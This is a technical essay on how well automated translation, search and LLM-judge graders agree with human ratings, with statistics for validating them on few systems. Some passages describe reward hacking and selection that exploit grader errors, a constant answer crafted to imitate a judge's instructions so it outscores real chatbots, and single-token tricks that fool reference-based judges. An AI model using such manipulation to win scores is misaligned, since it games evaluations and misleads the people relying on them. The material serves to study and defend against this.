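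### When almost every model passes

A safety benchmark can no longer rank models once most of them rarely fail. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that 11 of the 22 models with jailbreak scores refused every request in one test, so the test can't order the 55 pairs they form, out of 231 in total. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which audits HarmBench as part of the HELM Safety leaderboard, points out that a dataset can target the right behaviour and still fail to distinguish the models on the leaderboard. The same dataset may still distinguish weaker models.

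Models with identical scores can differ in safety. On 200 requests, a model that fails 0.1% of the time has an 82% chance of a perfect score, and a model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 37% chance. Reliably distinguishing failure rates of 1% and 2% takes roughly 2,300 requests per model. Adding requests helps with this problem only if the grader labels the responses correctly, and it doesn't correct a constant bias.

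At low failure rates, the grader's mistakes can determine the ranking. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If a model gives harmful responses 0.5% of the time, the classifier would flag about 2.4% of its responses, and more than four-fifths of those would be safe. If the classifier makes more mistakes on one model because of its style, such as writing long refusals that describe the danger, the ranking would mostly reflect style.

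### Audits tested on deliberately flawed models

Researchers can also test a safety audit on models they have deliberately trained to have a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to deceive users. They then know what the audit should find, but each model takes work to build, so a test may include only a few.

If an audit finds the flaw in five out of five models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten out of ten would raise this limit to 74%, and it would take 29 out of 29 to show a rate of at least 90%. Similarly, an audit that correctly clears five out of five normal models could still wrongly flag up to 45% of other normal models.

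These figures apply only if the flawed models are independent examples. Five versions of one base model, all trained with the same method, are closer to a single example. The training can also leave traces unrelated to the flaw. If the normal models in the test had no extra training, an audit could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting those traces. Researchers can check for this by including models that had the same kind of training on harmless data. If the audit flags those models too, it is probably detecting the training and not the flaw.

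## Graders that passed validation and failed on later systems

Researchers usually validate a grader on the systems available at the time and then keep using it on newer ones. Several graders that agreed closely with people on the earlier systems made serious mistakes on the later ones.

### BLEU and unfamiliar kinds of translator

Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 and tested it on five sets of Chinese–English translations, three by commercial programs and two by human translators. BLEU correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of judges who knew only English and at 0.96 with those of bilingual judges. But five sets are a small sample, and these were easy to rank because the human translations were much better than the programs' output.

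BLEU clearly failed in a 2005 translation competition held by NIST, the US standards institute. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) reported that human judges ranked one Arabic–English entry first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among a program's suggested phrases and editing the result.

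The other six entries in the analysis were all statistical systems, which learn phrase translations from large collections of translated text. Across those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in judges' ratings of how well the translations preserved the meaning. Adding the edited entry cut this to 14%.

The researchers then compared Systran, a program built on hand-written rules, with two statistical French-to-English systems. They trained one of the statistical systems on only 1/64 of the data to bring its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran.

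A rule-based program or a human editor may lose BLEU points for expressing the reference translation's meaning in different words. Developers had also tuned most of the six statistical systems at NIST to raise BLEU, which gave those systems a further advantage.

Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018) collected 284 correlations from 34 papers. The correlations varied widely, partly depending on the kinds of systems the studies compared. Reiter concluded that the evidence supported BLEU as a diagnostic tool for developing translation systems, but not for judging single texts or testing scientific hypotheses.

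### Trained graders take the lead

By 2022, neural networks trained on human scores led the WMT rankings of automated graders. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) was subtitled "Stop Using BLEU". COMET-22, one of the leading trained graders, put 84.2% of 564 system pairs in the same order as human raters, who were mainly professionals, compared with 70.7% for BLEU. The comparisons covered 13 language pairs, with about ten systems in each.

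The ranking had been different in 2021, a year earlier. WMT's main measure then was accuracy on system pairs from only three language pairs. Eight graders shared the top significance cluster, including chrF, a formula that compares character sequences, but not COMET.

The result also depended on who did the rating. For six other language pairs, crowd workers compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the source text. Against their ratings, BLEU ordered 65.3% of 329 pairs of systems correctly and COMET-22 62.6%. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers quickly compared the wording of the two texts without trying to understand them, which would favour a grader like BLEU that also compares wording. A grader can therefore seem to fail because the human ratings used to check it were collected differently.

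The 2022 organizers anticipated one later problem by adding translations from systems that sampled 256 candidates for each sentence and kept the one that scored best on BLEU, BLEURT or COMET-20, an older version of COMET. COMET-22 still came second among 20 graders in the overall ranking. But only two or three of the 14 or 15 machine translators for each language pair worked this way, and the organizers built them on a deliberately modest translation model.

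Two years later, large language models made up much of the competition. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the trained graders still worked. COMET-22 had a soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) of 0.879 on English–German, 0.778 on English–Spanish and 0.813 on Japanese–Chinese. BLEU scored 0.736, 0.512 and 0.740 on the same pairs.

This evidence covered a new kind of system, but few examples of it. Each language pair had only 13 to 17 translations to rank, and many models took part in all three pairs. If COMET-22's 0.778 on the 13 English–Spanish systems were an ordinary pairwise accuracy, the Fisher formula would give a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.89.

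The organizers had also sent only the systems with the highest automated scores to human raters. This saves money, but if the graders badly underrate a good system, the raters never see it, so the validation can't reveal the error.

The one early sign of trouble came from two language pairs new to the competition, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. Developers had no human scores for these pairs to train their graders on. GEMBA-ESA, an LLM judge not trained on human scores, ranked behind many graders on English–German but was in the top cluster on both new pairs.

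### The reversal at WMT 2025

In 2025 the old formulas overtook COMET-22. The table shows system-level agreement for graders included in all three years. The 2022 figures are pairwise accuracies, and the later ones are SPA averaged over language pairs. The last column excludes translation systems whose developers had probably tuned them to automated graders.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025, all systems | 2025, selected systems |
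|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language pairs | 13 | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| COMET-22 | 0.842 | 0.823 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.785 | 0.734 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.762 | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.663 | 0.770 | 0.769 |

The 2022 version of COMET-22 combined two models, while the later figures come from the publicly released default model. That difference can't explain the drop between 2024 and 2025, because the organizers ran the same model in both years.

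For the last column, Lavie and colleagues kept mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. COMET-22 gained 0.061 on these systems, roughly half of what it had lost since 2024. MetricX-25, a trained grader from another developer, gained 0.045. GPT-4.1 and the formulas hardly changed.

The comparison supports the suspicion that tuning had distorted the graders' scores, but it doesn't isolate the effect. Leaving out the suspected systems also removed many specialized translation models, so the remaining systems differed from the excluded ones in type as well as training. Tuning also doesn't explain the other half of the reversal, in which chrF rose by 0.090 and BLEU by 0.107 between 2024 and 2025, because neither gain depended on the suspected systems.

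The organizers offer several other explanations. They chose harder source texts and longer, paragraph-like segments, which left fewer segments per language pair. The competition also covered many more languages, with larger differences in translation quality. Ordinary pairwise accuracy gave nearly the same scores as SPA, so SPA itself was not the cause.

Larger differences in quality between systems probably helped the formulas in 2025. The organizers kept only high-scoring systems in 2024 and removed one very weak outlier, but in 2025 they deliberately included a wide range. That should have raised agreement for every grader, so the fall in COMET-22's agreement is more striking.

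The formulas also depend on the quality of the reference translations. Human raters put the reference in a top cluster of its own in five language pairs, but only around the middle in three others. Agreement for BLEU and chrF was about 0.15 lower in those three than in the five, while COMET-22's was only 0.04 lower. Several LLM judges that don't use references had higher agreement in the three, by up to 0.20. The two groups cover different languages, so reference quality may not explain the whole difference. Still, BLEU's good result in 2025 may not carry over to a test with worse references.

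The systems from the previous section that answered in the wrong language or dialect made a mistake that had rarely appeared in the output these graders scored before. Others used the wrong script, writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task asked for Cyrillic. An automated filter was supposed to catch major problems before the human evaluation, but it let these systems through. COMET-22 had an F1 score of 42% at flagging disastrous Serbian translations, compared with 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for a second human annotator.

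### Harder choices and new kinds of text

*In the Blind* (2026) also found weak agreement with people on single translations, even for graders that had done well at WMT. It used the 2025 data, with translations from 37 systems, and looked at only the translation of each paragraph that people had rated best. Among these, MetricX correlated with the human scores at 0.495, xCOMET at 0.166 and CometKiwi at 0.071. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because the best translations differ little in quality. But on pairs of translations from the full set, the three graders still agreed with the human preference only 56% to 58% of the time.

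*When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) tested graders on 1,444 Chinese–English translations of social media posts. CometKiwi correlated at 0.212 with human judgments, xCOMET at 0.055 and BERTScore at −0.115. The correlations may be low partly because the human scores also covered cultural appropriateness and whether the translation followed the required format, neither of which these graders were designed to measure.

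Both results are consistent with the earlier rankings of whole systems, but they show that a grader's success at ranking systems on news or speech is a poor predictor of how well it will choose between two good translations or score a joke from social media.

### What happens when developers optimize for a grader

A system that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score will also select the grader's mistakes. Suppose the candidates for a sentence vary in real quality with a standard deviation of q points, and the grader's errors vary independently with a standard deviation of e points. If both follow a normal curve, choosing the best-scoring of n candidates raises the real quality and the error by these amounts on average:

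gain in quality = mₙ × q² / √(q² + e²)

gain in error = mₙ × e² / √(q² + e²)

Here mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.8 for 256 candidates. With q = 3 and e = 4, the grader reports an improvement of about 14 points, of which 5 are real and 9 are errors in the system's favour.

Suppose a competitor's translations are really 8 points better than the original system's, but the competitor doesn't optimize for the grader. People would rate the competitor 3 points above the optimized system, while the grader would score it 6 points below. Adding test sentences would make the wrong result more certain, because the optimized system benefits from the same kind of selection on every sentence.

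Switching to another grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the two graders' errors are equally large and correlate at 0.5, about half of the 9 undeserved points would remain. This could explain why removing the suspected systems in 2025 helped many graders related to COMET, even though developers probably hadn't tuned their systems to each one.

Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a system to earn higher scores, can exploit a grader's mistakes more than choosing among candidates does. *Mending the Holes* (2026) gives examples of bad translations that MetricX scores highly, and reports that such scoring errors lead to reward hacking, in which training exploits them instead of improving the translations.

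WMT's organizers warned about these biases before measuring them. In 2024 Freitag and colleagues called bias from choosing translations by automated score "an emerging challenge for metrics". *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), which used only automated scores, cautioned that its ranking might favour systems that use an automated grader to choose among candidate translations, and said that the human ranking would replace it. After the 2025 results, Lavie and colleagues advised developers not to evaluate a system with any grader used in its training.

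### New conditions at WMT 2026

The organizers' paper on graders at the 2026 conference was titled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. The title suggests that large commercial models no longer have the clear lead at ranking systems that GPT-4.1 had in 2025.

Changes in the competition make it hard to compare a grader's 2026 results with its earlier ones. WMT (2026) lists 21 language pairs, 11 of them new, and a new procedure for human rating. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch, while the 2026 references are edited machine translations or synthetic translations. A reference edited from one system's output will probably share more wording with that system's translations, which could give that system an advantage on formulas such as BLEU. If a grader's agreement with people changes,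 the cause could be the translation systems, the languages, the references or the raters.

Grader developers had to prepare for these conditions with older data. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tuned an LLM judge on English–German data from 2023 and English–Chinese data from 2025. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they took 2,000 segments, treated half as error-free and inserted random mistakes into the rest. They admit to "the cardinal sin of extrapolating from not necessarily representative development data", although they had seen similar patterns across the languages and subjects they tested.

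One early result resembles BLEU's failure in 2005, but in reverse. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranked the 2026 systems with a judge based on GPT-4.1 mini before the human scores came out. Machine translations edited by people ranked 1.3 on average, while translations people wrote from scratch ranked 13.3. Only two language pairs included both kinds, and in each the edited translation ranked first and the one written from scratch ranked fifteenth.

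Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The edited translations may be more polished, or the judge may prefer translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as machine translations tend to do. Only the human scores can show which is right. If the judge does penalize freer translations, ranking machine systems might not reveal it, however many are included.

### A search system that contains the grader

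UMBRELA, the LLM judge of search results discussed in the section on chance, was tested on systems from TREC, a yearly competition in which teams submit search results and human assessors decide which are relevant. Its tau with the assessors was 0.89 on 75 systems and 0.84 on the best 60, but it gave one system a score of 0.81, while people gave it 0.63.

With so many systems, one such error hardly affects tau. Even if it moved the system up 30 places, tau would fall by only 0.02. The error would be obvious, though, in a plot of each system's two scores.

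*LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, which re-examined UMBRELA, focuses mainly on circularity. Many search systems already use a language model to reorder their results. If a developer uses the grader's model and instructions for this step, the system returns the documents that the grader will later score highly.

Suppose that when a grader marks a document as relevant, people agree 70% of the time. A search system that returns only documents the grader has marked as relevant would get a perfect score from the grader, but people would find only 70% of its results relevant. Another system might return results that people find relevant 80% of the time and the grader marks as relevant 85% of the time. People would rank this system above the first, but the grader would rank it below. The grader's scores also couldn't show any further progress, because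 the first system already has the highest possible score.

Researchers who favour LLM grading reply that it works well for the systems that teams actually submit. Upadhyay and colleagues, who ran the original comparison at TREC in 2024, concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace human ones for measuring how well whole systems perform. They also found that involving people in the LLM's grading did not bring the ranking closer to the fully human one. Human assessors were stricter than UMBRELA, but the ranking would not change if UMBRELA were equally lenient towards every system. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft had earlier reported that language models labelled search results about as accurately as human labellers and were similarly good at identifying the best systems.

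These are good arguments for using LLM judges on ordinary search systems, where the judges save a lot of labour. But the arguments don't answer the objection about circularity, because high average agreement is weak evidence of how accurately a grader scores a system built around it. The systems were also less varied than their number suggests, since the TREC runs came from only 19 teams.

### A constant answer that beat real chatbots

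Zheng, Pang and colleagues demonstrated a more extreme failure in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024). Their "null model" gave the same answer to every question, yet it had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. All three results were better than the verified results of real models at the time.

An LLM judge receives its instructions, the question and the answers as one long text. The constant answer was written to imitate the layout of those instructions, so that the judge could not tell which part it was supposed to evaluate. The researchers improved the answer by automated trial and error, using public questions instead of the benchmarks' own.

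AlpacaEval's length-controlled score had a correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena across 38 models, one of the best validation results for any LLM judge. Those models form 703 pairs, but all 38 tried to answer the questions. The validation was therefore good evidence about ordinary chatbots, but it didn't test the score on answers designed to manipulate the judge.

Zheng and colleagues tried two simple defences, rewording the judge's instructions and filtering out text to which a language model assigned low probability, but neither was sufficient. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues showed in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that much cruder tricks could work on judges that compare an answer with a known solution. These judges sometimes accepted a single colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:" with nothing after it, as a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues trained a more resistant judge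 by adding empty answers of this kind, labelled as wrong, to its training data. That protects against known tricks, but a developer may find others or a training process may produce them.

### Which failures more systems would have caught

A validated grader can fail later because it was validated on a small, unlucky sample of systems, because it is used on a new kind of system, or because systems were optimized against it. A larger validation reliably fixes only the sampling problem. When luck is the cause, the grader was never as good as it seemed, and its agreement would also fall on new systems of the old kind. Chance may have contributed to the change in the leading graders between 2021 and 2022, when WMT moved from three language pairs to a much broader set of tests.

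When a grader fails on a new kind of system, its original validation result may still have been accurate for the systems in the study. A larger random sample of systems would have been more likely to include the new kind, but only if some examples already existed.

| Case | Would more systems of the same kind have helped? | What could have exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU in 2005 | No | One edited or rule-based translation |
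| COMET-22 in 2025 | Only with the part due to chance | More languages, and systems tuned to current graders |
| UMBRELA | No, it already had 75 | A system that uses the grader to order its results |
| AlpacaEval | No, it already had 38 | An answer written to manipulate the judge |

BLEU's weakness was the easiest to find in advance, because rule-based translators and human editors already existed in 2002. COMET-22's was harder to find because, although WMT included a few optimized systems in 2022, they used an older grader and a weaker translation model than later competitors did.

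Systems optimized for a grader are the hardest to represent in its validation, because developers often don't build them until the grader's popularity gives them a reason to. This happened with BLEU when developers tuned statistical translators to it. BLEU's agreement in 2025 may have held up partly because few developers still optimize for it, and that agreement could fall if they started again.

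## How to validate a grader when few systems are available

A team that expects a tau of about 0.8 and wants to estimate it to within about 0.1 needs 27 systems, and many more if the tau is lower. Validations of LLM judges commonly use fewer than ten systems. Researchers can get more evidence from a small set of systems in several ways, or they can check the grader directly on the systems they want to compare.

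### How many systems are enough

Bonett and Wright rearrange the Fisher interval to give the number of systems needed for a chosen width w. For a 95% interval around Kendall's tau, the first approximation is

N = 4 × 0.437 × (1 − τ²)² × (1.96/w)² + 4

Here τ is a guess at the result, based on earlier studies or expert opinion. For a τ of 0.8 and an interval 0.2 wide, the formula gives 25.8, which rounds up to 26 systems. For a τ of 0.6 and the same interval width, it gives 72.8, which rounds up to 73.

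A second step corrects for the interval's uneven shape. It computes the actual width w₀ of the Fisher interval with N systems, then replaces N with (N − 4)(w₀/w)² + 4. With 26 systems, the interval around 0.8 is slightly wider than 0.2, so the answer rises to 27. For a tau of 0.6 it stays at 73. Bonett and Wright's results for other cases are:

| Expected τ | Interval 0.3 wide | Interval 0.2 wide | Interval 0.1 wide |
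|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46 | 99 | 382 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 73 | 280 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 49 | 180 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 27 | 93 |

A team that overestimates tau when planning a study will test too few systems. If it plans for a tau of 0.8, tests 27 systems and gets 0.6, its interval runs from 0.40 to 0.75. Planning for the lowest plausible tau is safer.

The formula makes the same assumptions about the scores as the Fisher interval. It also assumes that the systems are independent random draws from the kind of system the grader will later score. Most teams use whatever models they have, often several from one developer, and 27 models from five developers provide less evidence than 27 unrelated ones.

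Perlitz and colleagues recommend a much lower minimum of ten models, chosen as randomly as possible from different sizes, architectures and training methods. With ten systems and a tau of 0.8, the Fisher interval runs from 0.52 to 0.93, which means that between 24% and 4% of pairs are in the wrong order. Ten systems are therefore just about enough to rule out a grader that gets a quarter of pairs wrong, but not enough to distinguish a good grader from an excellent one.

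A team with a fixed budget for human ratings can often compare more systems by rating fewer outputs from each. For example, 5,000 ratings could cover 1,000 outputs from each of five systems or 200 from each of 25. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of each system's human average rises from 0.8 to 1.8 points. That makes systems with similar averages harder to rank, but the study provides 300 pairs of systems to compare instead of ten.

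### Pooling many small comparisons

A company may never have 27 translation systems for one language, but it may compare two or three at a time in dozens of languages. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) pooled such comparisons from Microsoft in *To Ship or Not to Ship*. Each human evaluation, which they call a campaign, covered two to four systems and about 500 sentences. Paid bilingual annotators rated every translation from 0 to 100.

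The researchers compared systems only within a campaign, because only systems in the same campaign were rated under equal conditions. Some graders' scores have different ranges in different languages, so they checked only whether the grader and the annotators ranked the same system higher, not by how much. The pooled data contained 3,344 pairs of systems.

| Pairs of systems | Number | COMET correct | BLEU correct |
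|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,344 | 83.4% | 74.6% |
| Human difference significant at the 5% level | 1,717 | 96.5% | 88.2% |
| Significant at the 5% level but not at 0.1% | 541 | 90.6% | 74.3% |
| Significant at the 5% level, parliamentary discussions only | 78 | 93.6% | 61.5% |

With this many pairs, researchers can examine cases that a single small study could not. The third row covers differences that were probably real but less clear-cut, and BLEU got about a quarter of them wrong. Pooling can also hide weaknesses. The last row shows BLEU's poor results on transcripts of parliamentary discussions, which were not visible in its overall figure. A pooled average describes a new language or task well only if the grader works about equally well across languages and tasks.

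The pairs are not independent either. Suppose 50 campaigns each compare four systems, for 300 pairs in total. If a grader's successes within a campaign have a correlation of 0.3, a standard correction for grouped data gives

300 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 120

The 300 pairs then provide about as much evidence as 120 independent ones. A bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole campaigns instead of single pairs.

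Pooling helps much less when the comparisons reuse the same systems. Five multilingual models tested in 20 languages form 200 pairs, but those pairs still cover only five models. If a grader overrates one model's style in every language, that bias can affect 80 of the pairs. Resampling the languages would not show how the grader might treat a sixth model. Kocmi and colleagues' data also contain related systems, since many campaigns compared a new candidate with Microsoft's best system at the time.

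### Mixing outputs to make artificial systems

Researchers can also create artificial systems by mixing the outputs of two real ones, as Graham and Liu proposed in *Achieving Accurate Conclusions in Evaluation of Automatic Machine Translation Metrics* (2016). This requires no new ratings, because every translation already has a human score.

Apart from sampling noise, a mixture's average lies between those of its two sources. In the hypothetical study that opened this discussion, people gave systems B and C averages of 70 and 60, while the grader gave them 6 and 7. A half-and-half mixture would score about 65 with people and 6.5 with the grader. People would therefore rank B first, the mixture second and C third, and the grader would reverse that order. Adding 98 mixtures in different proportions would produce 100 systems and 4,950 pairs, and the grader would get every pair wrong because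 of its one original mistake about B and C.

Mixtures are useful for comparing graders that tie on the real systems. Whether a mixture of A and D ranks above B depends on how far apart the grader puts the three systems, which the original ranking doesn't show. But a confidence interval that counts mixtures as real systems is far too narrow. With 1,000 mixtures and a tau of 0.8, the Fisher interval would be only 0.03 wide, even if every output came from the same five systems.

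Changing a system's behaviour can test the grader on a kind of answer that the original systems may not have produced, which mixing can't do. The concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo did this for AlpacaEval. Each variant of this kind needs new human ratings.

### Leaving out whole model families

Models from one developer often share a style, so a grader that misjudges one may misjudge the others too. Leaving out all of that developer's models shows how much the validation result depends on them, while leaving out only one is a weak test because similar models remain.

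Suppose a study compares nine systems, three from each of the families X, Y and Z. The grader gets five pairs wrong, three between X and Y and two between X and Z.

| Systems included | Pairs | Wrong | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 36 | 5 | 0.72 |
| Without X | 15 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Without Y | 15 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Without Z | 15 | 3 | 0.60 |

The grader's errors all come from comparing X with other families, where it orders only 13 of 18 pairs correctly. A study that included only Y and Z would have missed the problem.

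If the team used the validation data to choose a prompt or fit a length correction, it should repeat that step without one model family, then test the grader on pairs that include that family. This resembles grading a model from a new developer. An LLM judge's own family is the most obvious one to omit, since judges sometimes favour their own company's systems.

Three families are still too few for a useful margin of error. The jackknife, which estimates uncertainty from results that each omit one group, gives a standard error here of

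√( (2/3) × Σ(τ without one family − average of the three)² ) = 0.24

With only three families, a 95% margin of error is 4.3 times the standard error, or about 1 on the tau scale. The test can reveal dependence on one of those families, but it provides almost no evidence about how the grader would treat a fourth.

### Correcting the grader on the systems being compared

Each of these methods uses a grader's results on some systems to predict how it will score others. A team can avoid that prediction by having people rate a random sample of outputs from the systems it wants to compare. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines those ratings with the grader's scores on all the outputs.

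In their 2026 paper on saving annotation, Gao and colleagues adapt the method to the difference between two systems. Suppose people rate both systems' outputs on L randomly chosen items, and the grader also scores another U items. The estimate can be written as

difference = d̄ + λ × (f̄ᵤ − f̄ₗ)

Here d̄ is the average difference between the systems' human ratings on the rated items. f̄ₗ is the average difference between their grader scores on those same items, and f̄ᵤ is the average difference between their grader scores on the unrated items. Because people rated a random sample, f̄ₗ and f̄ᵤ are equal on average, however biased the grader is. The second term therefore adds no bias for any fixed λ and only offsets some of the random error from which items people rated.

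The best weight λ depends on how well the grader's differences f follow the human differences d from item to item:

λ = Cov(d, f) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(f))

A useless grader gets a weight near zero, which leaves the human average almost unchanged.

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, answer 1,000 prompts, and people rate both answers to 100 of them. On those 100, people put A ahead by 5 points, while the grader puts B ahead by 4. On the other 900, the grader puts B ahead by 3. Across prompts, the human differences have a standard deviation of 25, the grader's have one of 20, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The weight is then 300/(1.11 × 400), or 0.675, and the estimate is

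5 + 0.675 × (−3 − (−4)) = 5.7

| Method | Estimated lead of A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 1,000 prompts | −3.1 | −4.3 to −1.9 |
| People alone, 100 prompts | 5.0 | 0.1 to 9.9 |
| Both combined | 5.7 | 1.6 to 9.7 |

The grader alone picks the wrong system with high confidence. Its constant bias towards B cancels out in the combined estimate because it affects the rated and unrated prompts equally. The estimate rises from 5.0 because the grader scored A a little worse on the rated prompts than on the rest, which suggests that the rated prompts happened to be slightly unfavourable to A.

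The method works with only two systems and assumes nothing about any others, but every new system needs its own human ratings. A team that tests dozens of versions a week may not be able to afford them, so it would still have to rely on a validation done on earlier systems for routine choices and collect new ratings only for important ones.

### How many ratings the correction saves

The limit on label savings described earlier, n/(1 − ρ²), applies however many outputs the grader scores. For a total of N items, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human ratings that would be equally informative without the grader:

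L / (1 − ρ² × (1 − L/N))

When two systems are compared on the same items, ρ is the correlation between the grader's score differences and the human score differences. In the chatbot example, ρ² is 0.36, so 100 human-rated prompts combined with the grader's scores give about as much precision as 148 human-rated prompts alone.

Gao and colleagues measured the squared correlation on translation data from WMT 2022 to 2024, averaging it over all pairs of systems. When there are many unrated items, the squared correlation equals the share of human ratings that the grader can save. The table shows the grader that saved the most ratings on each of five datasets.

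| Dataset | Systems | Best grader for saving ratings | System-level τ | Ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 14 | MetricX | 0.58 | 15.5% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 15 | MetricX | 0.83 | 13.5% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 14 | COMET-22 | 0.74 | 9.3% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 15 | CometKiwi | 0.87 | 18.6% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 17 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.91 | 10.1% |

The Japanese–English grader had a much higher system-level tau than the English–German one but saved fewer ratings. A grader gets a high tau by ordering the systems' averages correctly, but the number of ratings it saves depends on how well it predicts which individual items show a large difference between two systems.

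None of these graders would be worth using by Arawjo's rule of thumb. He recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes a set of human ratings as informative as one about 1.5 times as large, and advises against using a grader below 0.2. But a team that already has the grader's scores can use them to collect a tenth fewer human ratings at almost no extra cost, so the rule makes more sense for someone deciding whether to build a grader.

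The correction also made confidence intervals more reliable. When Gao and colleagues used only the scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, their 95% intervals contained the true difference in human ratings only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

Both systems should produce outputs for the same rated items. Using different items for each system raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

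### When there are few ratings

With very few ratings, the correction becomes unreliable. Gao and colleagues simulated two equally good systems with 20 rated items and 800 unrated ones. A standard test based on the normal curve should have had a false positive rate of 5%, but the rate reached 12% in the worst case. Most of the problem came from estimating the variances and covariance from so little data.

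A permutation test kept the rate at about 5%. It centres the grader's differences on zero, then for each item randomly reverses the signs of the human and grader differences together, recalculating λ every time. The test assumes the differences are spread symmetrically around their averages.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per system. His software, evalstats, gives no corrected results below 15. It also adjusts λ to make the method more stable in small samples. If the judge happens to match all the human ratings, the correction is calculated as if the judge never made errors. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items for each system, with small errors in opposite directions, and disclosing them.

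One of his examples uses 860 real essays by students learning English, grouped into four topics that stand in for the AI systems being compared. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). When six LLM judges scored the same essays, their averaged scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002).

Checking the judges against human ratings of 30 essays per topic would have given a weighted kappa of 0.66, which counts as "substantial agreement" on a common scale and would have seemed to support the false finding. Using the same 120 ratings to correct the judges' scores gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them.

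In his simulations with scores from 1 to 5, uncorrected judges produced false findings most often when agreement was between about 0.8 and 0.9. This is probably because even a small constant bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error.

The people who choose or tune the judge should use data separate from the rated sample. If they adjust its prompt to fit that sample, the judge will make fewer mistakes there than on the remaining outputs, and the correction will be too small.

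### What thousands of single outputs can show

A validation with four systems may still have thousands of rated outputs. These measure item-level agreement precisely and show how much the grader favours or disfavours each of the four systems, but they provide much less evidence about how much it would favour or disfavour a fifth.

Suppose people rate 1,000 outputs from each of four systems, and the grader's error has a standard deviation of 20 points across outputs. The study can then measure the grader's favour towards each system with a standard error of only 0.6 points. If the four measurements have a standard deviation of 4 points, the grader's favour towards a new system will probably be of a similar size. But four values give a poor estimate of that spread. If favour is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 14.9 points.

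The earlier formula for the chance of a correct order, Φ(g/(σ√2)), shows what this means for two new systems that are 10 points apart:

| Spread of favour between systems, σ | Chance of the correct order |
|---|---|
| 2.3, lower end of the interval | 99.9% |
| 4.0, best estimate | 96% |
| 14.9, upper end of the interval | 68% |

Rating 100,000 outputs instead of 4,000 would hardly narrow this range. With 27 systems and the same standard deviation of 4, the interval would shrink to 3.2–5.5 points, and the chance of a correct order would be 90–99%.

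Large item-level samples are still valuable if researchers break the results down by system. The breakdown can reveal that a grader strongly favours one of the four systems, which a single agreement figure for all outputs would hide.

### What a validation report should state

A single tau leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a grader. The hypothetical entries below show that a report can supply the rest briefly.

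| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Number and kinds of systems | 12 chatbots from five developers, four of them versions of one model. None used this grader in training. |
| Spread of quality | Human averages run from 52 to 81 out of 100, with no outliers. |
| Agreement, with an interval for the choice of systems | τ = 0.73, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.88 (Fisher formula). |
| Dependence on one family | τ = 0.71 without the four related models. |
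| Agreement on close pairs | The grader ordered 8 of 14 pairs correctly when human averages differed by less than 3 points, and 49 of the other 52. |
| Graders tried | Six prompts. The team chose one using four other systems. |

This grader looks useful for rejecting weak chatbots, but there is little evidence that it can choose between two similar ones. The interval is probably too narrow, since four of the 12 systems are closely related. If the team had chosen the best of six prompts using these same 12 systems, tau would probably be lower on new systems.

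For LLM judges, Arawjo asks researchers to report the exact model version and prompt, how they chose the outputs for human rating, who the raters were and how well they agreed with one another. Kocmi and colleagues recommend publishing the systems' outputs so others can score them with different graders. Publishing the human and grader scores for each output would also let readers resample the systems, leave out a family of related systems or examine pairs of systems that are close in quality.
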